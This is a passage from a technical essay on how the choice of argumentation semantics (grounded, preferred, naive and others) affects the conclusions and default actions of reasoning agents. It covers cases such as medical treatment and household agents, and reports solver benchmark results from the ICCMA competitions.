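| Semi-stable | 62.84% | 68.10% | 65.80% |

"Coherent" participants were those who mostly followed conditions that all the tested semantics share, such as rejecting an argument when they accepted one of its attackers. The small differences in performance between grounded semantics and CF2 were not statistically significant, either among all participants or among the coherent ones.

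The result for grounded semantics may simply reflect how many arguments it left undecided. It did so for 48 of the 60, so someone who marked every argument "undecided" would have matched it 80% of the time. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that the larger graphs and the invented story made the task harder, so more participants chose "undecided" whenever they had some doubt. The last column is less informative about grounded semantics, because they selected that group for giving at least one coherent answer that grounded semantics did not predict. It is more useful for comparing CF2 with preferred semantics, and CF2 did better.

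A designer who wanted to match careful human judgment would therefore have more reason to choose CF2, which is hard to compute. In the satisfiability framework, each CF2 extension contains one literal from each pair x ⇄ ¬x, so some extension contains Φ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Cramer and van der Torre (2019) go further in *SCF2*, where they propose two principles that a rational judgment should satisfy, show that no existing semantics satisfies both, and define a new one that does. Neither the experiments nor these principles give a designer much reason to prefer grounded semantics, unless the agent should imitate people who abstain when in doubt.

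### Uses of naive semantics

Naive semantics takes even less computation than grounded semantics, so if designers chose a semantics mainly to save computation, one would expect them to use it widely. Its documented uses, however, are mostly limited to problems in which conflicts have no direction, where it gives the same extensions as preferred and stable semantics.

Database repair is the clearest case. For rules such as "each employee has one department", the designer can use the semantics that takes the least computation without changing the answer.

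Mahmood and colleagues also show what happens when this agreement ends. In their example of four rows, Tim works either in Marketing under Jon or in Sales under Axe, and Jon works either in Production under himself or in Distribution under Axe. Suppose the database must also list every supervisor as an employee. Axe is not listed, so the two rows that name him as supervisor must be removed. The only repair then puts Tim in Marketing and Jon in Production.

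To represent such a requirement, Mahmood and colleagues give each row an extra argument that attacks both the row and itself. Any row that lists the required employee attacks this extra argument and so defends the original row. Nothing defends the rows that name Axe, so preferred semantics excludes them and returns the one correct repair. Naive semantics does not require defense, so it still returns three sets, two of which include Axe as a supervisor.

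With both kinds of rule, deciding whether some repair contains a given row is NP-complete, and deciding whether every repair contains it is Π2P-complete. Mahmood and colleagues still use preferred semantics here because it gives the correct repairs.

In *On the Semantics of Simple Contrapositive Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Heyninck and Arieli find a similar agreement in systems that reason from assumptions with a logic such as classical logic. If adding an assumption to a set would cause a contradiction, the set already implies the negation of that assumption and therefore attacks it. The naive, preferred and stable extensions are then all the maximal consistent sets of assumptions. Naive semantics can still be hard to compute here, since testing whether a set of classical formulas is consistent is NP-complete.

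In the same systems, grounded semantics can produce an empty extension or more than one extension. Suppose the assumptions are p, ¬p and an unrelated statement s. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so p and ¬p together attack s. Every assumption is then attacked, and the grounded extension is empty, even though s belongs to every largest consistent set. Heyninck and Arieli also give an example with two grounded extensions. Both problems disappear if the designer includes an always-false statement among the assumptions. The contradictory set then implies this false statement, which the logic refutes without any assumptions, so s is defended. Without that addition, a designer who chose grounded semantics for its uniqueness might get more than one extension.

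### The reasons designers give

Recent systems offer a rough test of whether designers mention computational tractability. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which language models solve twelve kinds of argumentation problem and a program checks their answers. Eleven tasks use grounded semantics, and the only reason the paper gives is that it has a unique extension. As with LARA's reports, though, definite answers do not strictly require a unique extension, and the twelfth task covers other semantics too.

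*ArgRE* computes grounded extensions as a skeptical baseline and preferred extensions to accept more requirements. If there are several preferred extensions, it either keeps what they have in common or selects the one with the highest total priority.

Han and colleagues describe two more systems that use grounded semantics, ArgCheck for checking facts and LLM-ASPIC+ for reasoning with rules. They also describe systems that use numerical strengths instead of extensions. The table adds these to the systems discussed above. For ArgCheck and LLM-ASPIC+, "no reason given" means only that Han and colleagues' description gives no reason.

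| System | Semantics | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police fraud intake | Grounded | Caution and a single status |
| LARA | Grounded | Uniqueness, polynomial time and skepticism |
| ArgGYM | Grounded in eleven of twelve tasks | Unique extension |
| ArgRE | Grounded and preferred | Skeptical baseline; larger accepted sets |
| ABDA-NL | Grounded | No direct reason given, but explanations use the grounded game |
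| ArgCheck | Grounded | No reason given |
| LLM-ASPIC+ | Grounded | No reason given |
| ArgLLM, ArgRAG, Qnt-Arg | Numerical strengths | To score a claim or candidate answer |

Only LARA's designers list computing time as a reason. Uniqueness and caution each appear three times. Nobody in the table chose naive semantics.

The systems with numerical strengths also show that a method can be easy to compute without being cautious. In Qnt-Arg, each argument starts with a strength between 0 and 1, which its supporters raise and its attackers lower. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter with strength 0.6 and one attacker with strength 0.8. The attacker outweighs the supporter by 0.2, so the claim loses 20% of its strength and ends at 0.4. Qnt-Arg answers "true" at 0.5 or above and "false" below, so here it answers "false". Its graphs have no cycles, so one pass is enough to compute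 the strengths, but it always gives an answer, where an agent using grounded semantics might abstain.

This evidence comes from only a handful of papers, and most of the systems they describe are recent research prototypes that work with language models. The stated reasons may also be incomplete, because researchers in this field know that grounded semantics is easy to compute and may see no need to mention it.

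Uniqueness and caution also do not explain why these designers chose grounded semantics over ideal semantics. Ideal semantics also gives a single, cautious extension, though sometimes a larger one, so a designer who wanted only those two properties could use either. Yet none of the systems in the table uses ideal semantics. The designers may have wanted the most cautious option, or a definition that is easier to explain to police officers or auditors. They may also have avoided ideal semantics because acceptance under it is coNP-hard. Grounded semantics is easy to compute, unique and cautious, so a designer who chooses it for one of these properties gets the other two as well, and the designers' stated reasons cannot fully show which property led to the choice.

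## The case that a cheap semantics imposes values on an agent

A designer who chooses grounded semantics for its speed also gets its caution, whether or not anyone decided the agent should be cautious. If the agent only reports on a debate, this caution leaves more questions open. If the agent acts on its conclusions, the caution can also determine whether a patient gets treatment and whose objection succeeds.

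### How skeptical grounded semantics is

Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, count one extension as at least as skeptical as another if it is a subset of the other. For semantics with several extensions, one of their measures compares the arguments that belong to all of them. By this measure four semantics form a chain:

grounded ⊆ ideal ⊆ skeptical preferred ⊆ skeptical semi-stable

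The first two steps follow from the definitions, and the third holds because every semi-stable extension is also preferred.

Three graphs from earlier sections show that each step can make a difference:

| Attacks | Grounded | Ideal | Skeptical preferred | Skeptical semi-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ⇄ b, b → b | ∅ | {a} | {a} | {a} |
| a ⇄ b, a → c, b → c, c → d (care agent) | ∅ | ∅ | {d} | {d} |
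| p ⇄ q, q → r, r → s, s → t, t → r | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | {q, s} |

The order of skepticism depends partly on the acceptance rule. Under the credulous rule, preferred semantics accepts p, q and s in the last graph, while semi-stable semantics accepts only q and s, so semi-stable is now the more skeptical of the two. Grounded semantics is the most skeptical of the four under either rule.

Skepticism applies to rejecting arguments as well as accepting them. Baroni and colleagues treat "in" and "out" as equally committed labels, and only "undecided" as noncommittal. Under preferred semantics, the care agent rejects c, the argument for withholding treatment, in both extensions. Under grounded semantics, it leaves c undecided, so the case for withholding treatment stays open.

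Grounded semantics is maximally skeptical only among semantics that select complete extensions. Naive semantics with the skeptical rule is more cautious in some cases and less cautious in others. Suppose m attacks n and nothing attacks m. Grounded semantics accepts m, but the naive extensions are {m} and {n}, so an agent using the skeptical rule accepts neither. Now suppose instead that n attacks both itself and m, and m attacks nothing. Grounded semantics accepts nothing, but the only naive extension is {m}, so the agent accepts m. The results differ because grounded semantics excludes arguments that lack an independent defense, while skeptical naive semantics excludes arguments involved in almost any conflict.

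Baroni and colleagues think the right level of skepticism depends on the task. For a problem such as a sudoku, they recommend stable semantics, because a puzzle without a solution should produce no extensions. For reasoning with imperfect rules of thumb, such as those for choosing a patient's treatment, they want a flaw in one part of the knowledge base not to affect unrelated parts. They also want an argument's status to depend only on its attackers, their attackers and so on. Among semantics based on admissible sets, complete, grounded, preferred and ideal semantics meet both conditions. Baroni and colleagues call the choice among these "to some extent a matter of taste". A designer who wants the agent to conclude as little as possible would choose grounded semantics, and one who wants it to conclude as much as possible would choose preferred. If they are right, a designer who chooses among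 these semantics by computing time is also using computing time to decide how much the agent should be willing to conclude.

### Ties and default actions

An agent that abstains on a question of fact can wait for more evidence, but one that abstains on what to do still does something, even if it only continues what it was doing before. Under grounded semantics, the care agent accepts neither treatment, so its action depends on a rule outside the semantics. If that rule is "do nothing without an accepted argument", the patient gets no treatment. The agent then behaves as if it had accepted withholding treatment, the only option that no complete extension (in Caminada's terms, no "reasonable position") includes.

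Like grounded semantics, preferred semantics with the skeptical rule accepts neither a nor b, because each is missing from one preferred extension. A designer who switched from that rule to grounded semantics to save time would affect only d, the message to the family, and not which treatment the patient gets.

Accepting d is not clearly better, though. If the agent accepts d but doesn't break the tie, it tells the family that treatment is under way while giving none. The grounded agent also gives no treatment, but at least it doesn't tell the family otherwise. Acting on d is safe only if something also picks a treatment.

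In an example from Baroni and colleagues, John, Mary and Suzy all want to ride a tandem, which has two seats. By a rule of thumb, each person who wants to ride will ride, and any two riders together give an argument that the third will not. The grounded extension includes the three wishes and the limit on seats, but no conclusion about who rides. In each of the three preferred extensions, two people ride. Nothing in the grounded extension is false, but an agent that used it to allocate seats would leave both empty.

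Whether inaction is the careful choice depends on the task. Doing nothing is usually safe when an agent proposes to delete files, but it may be the most dangerous option when an agent monitoring a patient's breathing proposes to raise an alarm. An argumentation framework does not record which option is the default, so grounded semantics treats both agents alike.

### Blocking a recommendation

People can also create ties deliberately. Suppose an agent accepts an unattacked argument for treatment A. Someone who opposes A then puts forward an argument for treatment B, and the two arguments attack each other. Under grounded semantics, the agent can no longer accept the argument for A, or any argument that relied on it for defense. The objector only needed an objection that no other argument attacks, and did not have to show that B is better or that A is harmful.

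Such objections can be easy to produce in structured systems. In the police fraud program, for instance, one more rule for the opposite conclusion may be enough. This favors whoever prefers the agent's default. An objector can block spending if the agent needs an accepted argument before it spends money, or keep a shipment moving if the agent needs one before it stops the shipment.

The same tactic works against skeptical preferred semantics, since the new extension containing B leaves out A. The credulous rule still allows A, but it also allows B. The usual protection is a priority or ranking of values that turns the mutual attack into a one-way attack.

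Grounded semantics has a further weakness when an objection undermines itself. Suppose argument a, for treatment A, rests on a note in the patient's chart which says that a doctor has verified the chart and found A suitable. Argument b rests on a second note, which says that every note in the chart is unreliable. The two arguments attack each other, but b also attacks itself, because the second note is in the chart too.

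This is the first graph in the table above. Preferred, stable, ideal and even naive semantics accept a, but grounded semantics withholds it.

The designer could delete every self-attacking argument in one quick pass before computing the extension. This solves the problem here but not in general. Suppose we replace b with three objections that attack one another in a circle, like the statements of Bert, Ernie and Elmo, and that a and each objection attack each other. None of the three can belong to an admissible set, so preferred and ideal semantics still accept a, and grounded semantics still accepts nothing. Deletion can also cause too much to be accepted. If a did not attack b, preferred semantics would leave a undecided, but after b is deleted every semantics accepts a.

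The self-attacking objection is the clearest case in which computational difficulty could change an agent's conduct without a good reason. If a designer rejected ideal semantics only because it is hard to compute, an incoherent objection could stop the resulting agent.

### Conclusions that hold on every resolution of a conflict

The care agent's d belongs to both preferred extensions, although a different argument defends it in each. A related case is the floating conclusion, a statement that every extension supports but through different arguments. *On Floating Conclusions* (Schuster, Broersen and Prakken, 2023) gives the example of Brigt Rykkje, who has a Norwegian name but was born in the Netherlands. His name suggests that he is Norwegian and his birthplace that he is Dutch, and the example assumes that he cannot be both. Norwegians and Dutch people tend to like ice skating, so he probably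 likes it either way.

Grounded semantics leaves both arguments about his nationality undecided, so the agent concludes nothing about skating. Under preferred semantics, each extension contains a different argument that he likes skating, so an agent that looks only for arguments shared by all extensions also misses the conclusion. To find it, the agent has to compare the extensions' conclusions.

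It may be right to leave such conclusions out. Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, imagines a man whose dying parents each have half a million dollars. He wants to put a large deposit on a yacht, but he will lose the deposit unless he inherits at least half a million. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother, but that their mother is leaving hers to the man. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister, but that their father is leaving his to the man.

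Both letters imply that the man will inherit half a million dollars. But they contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. They could both be wrong, since the father may be leaving his money to the brother and the mother hers to the sister. Horty asks whether the man should be less confident after the second letter than after the first. If so, a skeptical reasoner may coherently reject a floating conclusion, because it is less secure than one that the same argument supports in every extension.

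In another of his examples, two spies tell a commander that the enemy's main force has left a strong position. One saw it retreat through the mountains and noticed a diversionary group by the river. The other says the main force went by the river and the diversionary group through the mountains. The enemy may have sent out two diversions and stayed where it was. An agent using grounded semantics would not conclude that the position is weakly held, which could save the commander's troops.

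Horty also considers the objection that the answer depends on the stakes. If the deposit were one dollar, many people would pay it based on the two letters. He calls the objection intriguing but says that accommodating it would require a major change in how people think of these logics, which would have to grade conclusions by their support instead of classifying each as following or not. None of the semantics in the chain above takes the stakes into account, so choosing one means applying the same policy whether a mistake would be minor or serious.

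Schuster and colleagues compare ten examples and propose that a reasoner accept floating conclusions by default, with at least two kinds of exception:

- **A likely middle position.** Mary works in Vancouver and her spouse lives in Toronto, so she probably lives in one of those cities. Carol works in Alexandria, Virginia, and her spouse lives in College Park, Maryland. She may well live in neither, because Washington lies between them.
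- **A conflict that discredits the sources.** One witness says that Peter killed the victim with a knife, and another says that he used a gun. Their disagreement casts doubt on whether either of them saw Peter kill anyone.

The evidence for this proposal is informal. Schuster and colleagues asked people, most of them with an academic background, for their intuitions. Still, the exceptions depend on what the arguments are about, which an abstract graph leaves out. Grounded semantics is too cautious about Mary but suitably cautious about Carol, even though the two cases can have the same graph.

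They also describe a case in which the answer depends on the law. The police find stolen jewelry in a man's car, and he says he bought it. Both theft and buying stolen goods are crimes. According to a personal communication they cite, German courts can convict him of the crime with the lesser penalty, while Dutch courts need evidence of which crime he committed. An agent that used grounded semantics would follow the Dutch rule, while one that compared the conclusions of preferred extensions would follow the German rule, at least on whether he is punishable. A designer who chose between these two approaches by running time would be settling a question on which the two legal systems disagree.

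### What naive semantics does instead

Naive semantics takes even less computation, and its effects on an agent's conduct are harder to defend. Baroni and colleagues describe it as a greedy strategy whose only criterion is to avoid conflicts.

An agent assumes that a patient can take penicillin, because most patients can. A test then shows that this patient is allergic. The argument from the test attacks the argument from the general rule, but not the reverse. Every semantics that selects complete extensions accepts the test result and rejects the assumption. Naive semantics gives each argument an extension of its own, so the assumption, which has no defense, has the same standing as the test result that refutes it. With the credulous rule, the agent may prescribe penicillin on the refuted assumption. With the skeptical rule, it accepts neither argument and so ignores the test.

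This also makes blocking easier. Under grounded semantics, an objection has to attack a recommendation to block it. Under naive semantics with the skeptical rule, an objection can block a recommendation without attacking it. Even if only the recommendation attacks the objection, the two are in conflict, so some extension contains the objection and leaves out the recommendation, unless the objection attacks itself.

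Naive semantics can also accept a plan that nobody could carry out. In the tandem example, it has the same three extensions as preferred semantics and one more, which puts John, Mary and Suzy all on the tandem while also accepting that it cannot hold all three. No argument in that set attacks another. The set is attacked from outside, by arguments of the form "these two are riding, so the third is not", and it is not admissible because it does not defend against them. Baroni and colleagues use the example to show that a set without internal attacks can still have inconsistent conclusions.

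### Different rules for facts and actions

A designer does not have to apply one level of skepticism to everything. Prakken proposed in *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* (2006) that agents should, in some contexts, be skeptical about facts and credulous about actions.

His example is John, a lecturer who wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk in a distant town that day. He cannot work in his car, and he gets sick if he reads on the bus, so he must give up either the paper or the talk. If he has no reason to prefer one, he can rationally choose either. His friend Bob then mentions a train, on which John could work. Another friend, Mary, warns of a rail strike, but Bob doubts that it will happen. John has no reason to trust one friend more than the other. It would not be rational for him to believe there will be no strike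 because that is more convenient, and go to the station.

Prakken divides arguments into those about what is the case and those about what to do, and an argument about what to do can never attack one about what is the case. The method then has three steps:

1. Compute the grounded extension of the whole framework.
2. Delete every argument that has a factual attacker, unless the grounded extension attacks that attacker.
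3. Compute the preferred extensions of what remains. Each one is a defensible course of action, and the agent chooses among them.

All four of the care agent's arguments are about what to do, so step 2 deletes nothing. The agent chooses {a, d} or {b, d}, gives that treatment and tells the family.

Now suppose one record lists the patient as allergic to treatment A, another lists the patient as not allergic, and the two are equally reliable. The first record gives an argument that attacks a. Grounded semantics cannot determine which record is right, so step 2 deletes a. That leaves {b, d} as the only preferred extension, so the agent gives treatment B. Doubt about the allergy has broken the tie, which most doctors would probably accept.

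The result is less appealing if there is a similar doubt about treatment B. Step 2 then deletes b as well, which leaves c without attackers. The only preferred extension is {c}, so the agent withholds treatment and now has an accepted argument for doing so. Two unresolved doubts have the same effect as two proven allergies. Prakken reports a similar objection from Trevor Bench-Capon, that an agent whose options all rest on disputed facts could not rationally do anything.

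Prakken considers two alternatives. The agent could calculate expected utility, which may work well if it knows the probabilities and values involved, but it often doesn't know them. It could also show every defensible argument to a user and let the user decide. Prakken thinks this may be best in some contexts, but that it blurs an important difference between a disputed fact, which people can investigate, as John could by phoning the railway company, and a conflict between two equally good actions, which no fact settles. He therefore calls an arbitrary choice between such actions "perfectly rational". Baroni and Giacomin (2018), in *Some Considerations on Epistemic and Practical Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation*, describe the practical half of the proposal as a last resort, for cases where a ranking of values does not settle the conflict.

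Convenience played some part in this design too. Prakken gives two reasons for combining grounded with preferred semantics: Caminada had made a philosophical argument for it, and these were the only two semantics with elegant proof procedures in the form of a two-player game. The proposal limits the harder computation to practical arguments, meaning those about what to do, where abstaining is least useful. This does not remove the computational difficulty, since the satisfiability framework could consist entirely of practical arguments.

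### A contractualist framework for household agents

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, apply grounded semantics directly to moral choices. They start from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, under which an action is permissible if one can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each affected person's reasons become arguments for or against an action. An argument's weight reflects how strongly that person thinks the action promotes or violates one of their values. When two arguments support opposite verdicts, each defeats the other unless its own weight is lower. The grounded extension then determines the verdict, and the paper gives no reason for using grounded semantics.

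In the main example, a household agent knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is talking to another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy gives an argument of weight 3 against telling. The other person's autonomy gives one of weight 2 for telling, because people make better choices when they are informed. The first argument defeats the second, so the agent keeps the secret.

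Marcos-Vidal and colleagues do not discuss ties, but their definitions determine what happens in one. If the partner's autonomy also had weight 3, each argument would defeat the other, and the grounded extension would contain neither verdict. An agent that stays silent unless it has an accepted argument for speaking would then keep the secret, just as it did when privacy had the greater weight. An agent that answers questions by default would reveal it. Either way, one person gets what they want because of a default that was never weighed in the framework. Another reason of weight 2 for telling would not break the tie, because weaker reasons do not add up under contractualism.

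Preferred semantics with the skeptical rule would not change this, since it has one extension for each verdict. The framework also cannot produce conclusions like the care agent's d, because it forbids rules that use the verdict as a premise. If the strongest reason is on one side only, it defeats every opposing argument, and all semantics based on admissible sets reach the same verdict (leaving aside disputes about exceptions, such as whether someone consented). The values in this system therefore come mainly from the weights and the default action, and very little from choosing grounded over preferred semantics.

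The paper does reject excessive skepticism elsewhere. An earlier method built a separate framework for each person and accepted only the arguments that all their grounded extensions shared. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues call this "too conservative" for moral reasoning. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched, the owner's weak objection to the scratch might prevent agreement on swerving. Their method puts everyone's reasons into one framework so that the pedestrian's much stronger reason outweighs the owner's. They evidently cared about how abstention would affect the pedestrian, but their method has the same problem whenever the strongest reasons on the two sides are equal.

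They also warn that people could manipulate the result by changing their stated preferences. In the smoking example, the partner can block the verdict by raising the weight of autonomy from 2 to 3, and reverse it by raising the weight to 4.

### Referral, tie-breaking and the values in credulous semantics

A designer can prevent abstention from turning into inaction by sending undecided cases to a person. The police program, for example, can advise consulting a human expert. This works if someone is available in time and the undecided cases are few enough to review. Under grounded semantics, that person must also review some cases that ideal semantics would have settled, such as the one with the self-attacking objection, so an objector can still delay a decision, though no longer stop it.

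The designer can also add and publish a tie-breaking rule, such as the hospital policy that puts treatment A ahead of treatment B. This takes little extra computation, and patients and doctors can see the value judgement and dispute it.

A fixed rule, though, finds one defensible position, which may be the wrong one for the agent's goal. In the earlier framework for the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y), a rule that favors negated variables picks ¬x and ¬y. This leaves the first clause unsatisfied, so the agent rejects Φ. An agent that searched the preferred extensions would find one that contains Φ. Tie-breaking makes grounded semantics decisive with little computation, but it does not replace the search when options have to fit together.

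Replacing grounded semantics with a credulous one does not remove the value judgement either, because the agent still has to choose among the extensions. If it acts on the first extension its solver finds, the order in which the solver tries arguments may decide between treatments A and B. Nobody chose that criterion, just as nobody chose the grounded agent's default. It may also be harder to notice, since the agent always has a defensible argument for what it does. A random choice avoids systematic bias, but two identical patients may get different treatments.

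Semi-stable semantics can itself break a tie between arguments, and people can exploit that too. In the graph with p, q, r, s and t, it selects q over p only because q also settles the circle formed by r, s and t. Someone who wants q to win a tie could deliberately put forward three statements that undermine one another in a circle, with q attacking one of them. The same trick works under stable semantics, but not under grounded, ideal or preferred semantics, where nothing downstream of p and q can affect either argument.

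## How hard the costly semantics are in practice

If an agent can compute preferred or semi-stable semantics in the time it has, its designer does not have to choose the more cautious grounded semantics just to save computation. Worst-case results show only that some frameworks are hard, so they cannot settle whether the agent has enough time. Better evidence comes from the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA), where researchers have tested their programs against one another since 2015.

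### Acceptance as a satisfiability problem

Most of the leading programs translate a question about arguments into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula. The NP-hardness proof used the reverse translation, from formulas to frameworks.

Thimm, Cerutti and Vallati (2021), in *Fudge*, describe a program that encodes stable semantics with one variable per argument, which is true if the argument is in the extension. An argument is false exactly when at least one of its attackers is true. For the care agent, this gives three conditions:

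- a is true exactly when b is false
- c is true exactly when a and b are both false
- d is true exactly when c is false

The two solutions are the stable extensions {a, d} and {b, d}. To test whether every stable extension contains d, the program adds the condition that d is false. Then c must be true, so a and b must both be false, which violates the first condition. The formula has no solution, so one call to the SAT solver is enough to show that d is skeptically accepted.

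Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics also takes one call, because the program only needs to find an admissible set that contains the argument. For each attack, the formula has one clause that stops the agent from accepting both arguments and another that requires a counterattack if the agent accepts the target.

SAT solvers can still take exponential time, but they avoid some repeated work. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination in the rest of the search.

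### Repeated calls for harder problems

Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics would generally need an exponentially long formula. Dvořák, Järvisalo and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity-Sensitive Decision Procedures for Abstract Argumentation*, replace it with a series of short ones:

1. Ask whether some admissible set attacks the argument. If so, answer no, because a preferred extension that includes this set cannot include the argument.
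2. Otherwise, ask for a complete extension that lacks the argument and is not contained in any extension recorded so far. If there is none, answer yes.
3. Enlarge this set with further calls until it is a preferred extension.
4. If it still lacks the argument, answer no. Otherwise, record it and return to step 2.

For the care agent's d, step 1 finds nothing, since no admissible set contains c. Step 2 finds ∅, and step 3 enlarges it to, say, {a, d}. The program records this set because it contains d. The only complete extension without d is ∅, which is contained in {a, d}, so the program returns yes without computing {b, d}.

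The number of preferred extensions is therefore a poor predictor of running time. The earlier framework of 30 mutually attacking pairs has about a billion preferred extensions, but step 1 rejects any argument in it with a single call, because the other argument in its pair attacks it.

The loop can also need hundreds of millions of rounds on a framework of only 91 arguments. One such framework has 30 copies of the care agent's a, b and c, with every copy of c attacking one shared d. All 2³⁰ preferred extensions contain d. A complete extension that leaves exactly one pair of a and b undecided lacks d, and only two preferred extensions contain it, so the program must record at least one of those two. It therefore needs at least 2²⁹ rounds, or about 537 million. However, the graph has no odd-length cycles, so all its preferred extensions are stable. A program that checked for this first could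 settle the question with one call.

For semi-stable semantics, the loop enlarges the set of decided arguments instead. The problem has a shortcut when a stable extension exists, because it is then only as hard as under stable semantics.

Fudge tests skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics without computing any preferred extension. It uses a theorem that an argument belongs to every preferred extension exactly when two conditions hold: some admissible set contains the argument, and every admissible set that attacks such a set is part of an admissible set that also contains the argument. In the care agent's case, argument a fails the second condition because {b} attacks {a} and no admissible set contains both a and b. Argument d meets both conditions because {a} and {b} can each be enlarged to include d.

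Such choices of method had a large effect in the 2014 experiments. On graphs with 200 arguments, an older system that put the whole problem into one logic program exceeded a five-minute limit on 118 skeptical questions about semi-stable semantics, while the new program, CEGARTIX, had no timeouts. On 9,600 preferred-semantics questions about larger, grid-shaped graphs, CEGARTIX timed out on 305 when it searched for admissible sets in step 2, but answered all of them without entering the loop when it searched for complete extensions instead.

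### The main track in 2025

The sixth ICCMA used 322 frameworks, each with at least 100 arguments. Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, explain that the organizers picked a random argument in each framework for the programs to evaluate. They excluded arguments that attack themselves or have no attackers, because their status is obvious. A program had 1,200 seconds of processor time per framework. Its score was the number of seconds it took, or 2,400 if it failed to finish.

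The table gives the winning averages from ICCMA's *Results and Data*. The last column gives the largest share of frameworks on which each program could have timed out, calculated from its average. Each timeout counts as 2,400, so a program with an average of 127 can have timed out on at most 127/2,400 of the frameworks, or about 5%, even if it solved all the others instantly.

| Task | Winner | Average score | Unsolved by the winner, at most |
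|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, credulous | Fudge | 73 | 9 of 322 (3%) |
| Complete or preferred, credulous | mu-toksia | 88 | 11 (3%) |
| Stable, skeptical | Fudge | 103 | 13 (4%) |
| Preferred, skeptical | mu-toksia | 127 | 17 (5%) |
| Semi-stable, credulous | mu-toksia | 137 | 18 (6%) |
| Semi-stable, skeptical | Scallop | 173 | 23 (7%) |
| Ideal, whole extension | Fudge | 200 | 26 (8%) |

The scores roughly follow the complexity classes, but the differences are modest. Under preferred semantics, credulous acceptance is in NP and skeptical acceptance is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but the best score for skeptical acceptance is less than 50% higher. Ideal semantics has the worst score despite its lower complexity class, probably because the programs had to compute the whole extension instead of judging one argument.

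The organizers dropped grounded semantics in 2021, so the competition does not directly measure how much time a designer saves by choosing it.

### The frameworks that nobody solved

An average score combines many quick answers with a few timeouts. For the 2023 competition, *ICCMA 2023*, by Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, also reports how many of the 329 frameworks each program solved, so we can separate the two. On skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics, the winner's average score was 243, for a total of about 79,800. Its 30 timeouts account for 72,000 of that total. The remaining 7,800 seconds average about 26 seconds for each of the 299 solved frameworks.

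| Task in 2023 | Solved by the winner | Mean time when solved | Solved by no program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete or preferred, credulous | 312 of 329 | 21 s | 15 |
| Preferred, skeptical | 299 | 26 s | 26 |
| Semi-stable, skeptical | 284 | 34 s | 42 |
| Ideal, whole extension | 280 | 48 s | 35 |

Most frameworks were therefore either solved well within the limit or not solved at all. A designer cannot tell from the number of arguments which to expect. No program solved any of the 13 tasks on one randomly generated graph with 400 arguments, while at least one program solved each task on a graph with 2.5 million arguments.

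A graph's origin was a better guide to its difficulty. One generator was designed to produce graphs with many stable extensions, to penalize programs that list them all. For 22 of the 25 graphs it supplied, there was at least one task that no program solved. By contrast, at least one program solved each task on the graphs translated from planning problems, assumption-based frameworks and knowledge bases. These graphs are probably closer to what an agent would build from its own rules.

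The results also support the earlier worry that a time limit makes an agent's conclusions depend on its software. The 2023 winner for skeptical preferred acceptance, mu-toksia, solved 299 frameworks with one SAT solver and 290 with another. PORTSAT, which ran several SAT solvers in parallel, solved 310 frameworks on the credulous task but only 175 on the skeptical one.

More time helps somewhat. After the 2025 competition, the organizers ran programs longer to establish the correct answers for a separate track of inexact programs. The answers to 66 of the 2,254 questions in that track's seven acceptance tasks remained unknown.

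### Checking the answers

These programs are more complicated than the grounded procedure, so they are harder to get right. Before the 2023 competition, the organizers tested the entries on small random frameworks and found errors in several entries. One program, Crustabri, won nine tasks in the main track but was disqualified from the assumption-based track for wrong answers.

Checking an answer is easier than the worst case suggests, at least when the answer is no. In 2023, the answer to the skeptical question under preferred semantics was no for 271 of the 303 frameworks that any program solved. The 2025 rules let a program justify this answer with an admissible set that attacks the argument, which a checker can verify in polynomial time. When no such set exists, the program has to supply a preferred extension without the argument, and the checker must confirm that the extension cannot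 be enlarged.

The organizers did this in 2023 by using a SAT solver to search for a larger set and recording a proof that none existed. The method worked for nearly every answer, but on a few tasks the proofs were so large that the checker ran out of memory. No short certificate is known for a yes answer, and Järvisalo and colleagues consider checkable proofs for such answers a non-trivial next step.

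### Frameworks built from rules

Programs did worse on assumption-based argumentation, where the input is a set of rules. The best program, ASPforABA, averaged 344 on skeptical preferred acceptance and 294 on credulous acceptance, so it may have failed on up to 14% and 12% of the 320 cases, respectively.

The choice of test cases explains part of this. Apostolakis and colleagues took 120 of their cases from a generator designed to produce hard problems. In 2023, when all the cases came from a simple random generator, the same program averaged 157 on the skeptical task. It solved every case with up to 500 atomic statements and failed mostly on cases with 5,000.

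Another 120 of the 2025 cases came from a generator by Odekerken, whose work on the police fraud program was discussed earlier. ICCMA's *Benchmarks* lists them as "Benchmarks from the Wild". A real application inspired them, and they proved computationally simple for the competition's tasks. Odekerken had designed them for different reasoning tasks, however, and in the police program the hard questions were those about missing facts. This is only one application, but it is the most realistic test in the track, and the computation required by preferred semantics was not an obstacle there.

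Building the argument graph can take longer than evaluating it. ASPforABA works directly on sets of assumptions, while AcbAr translates the rules into an argument graph and passes it to mu-toksia. Although mu-toksia was one of the best programs in the main track, AcbAr averaged 937 on skeptical preferred acceptance. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) reports experiments on numerical strengths in which 92 of 1,440 frameworks exceeded a ten-minute limit while the program was still constructing arguments. In all 92, the rules could derive assumptions as well as other statements. Switching to grounded semantics would not have prevented these timeouts if the program still built the same arguments.

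### Frameworks that change

The dynamics track imitates a conversation in which an agent keeps receiving new arguments. In the 2023 version, each case had 64 rounds. The program answered 16 acceptance questions in each round, and the framework then changed by 32 additions or deletions of arguments. All 1,024 questions shared one limit of 1,200 seconds, or about 1.2 seconds per question.

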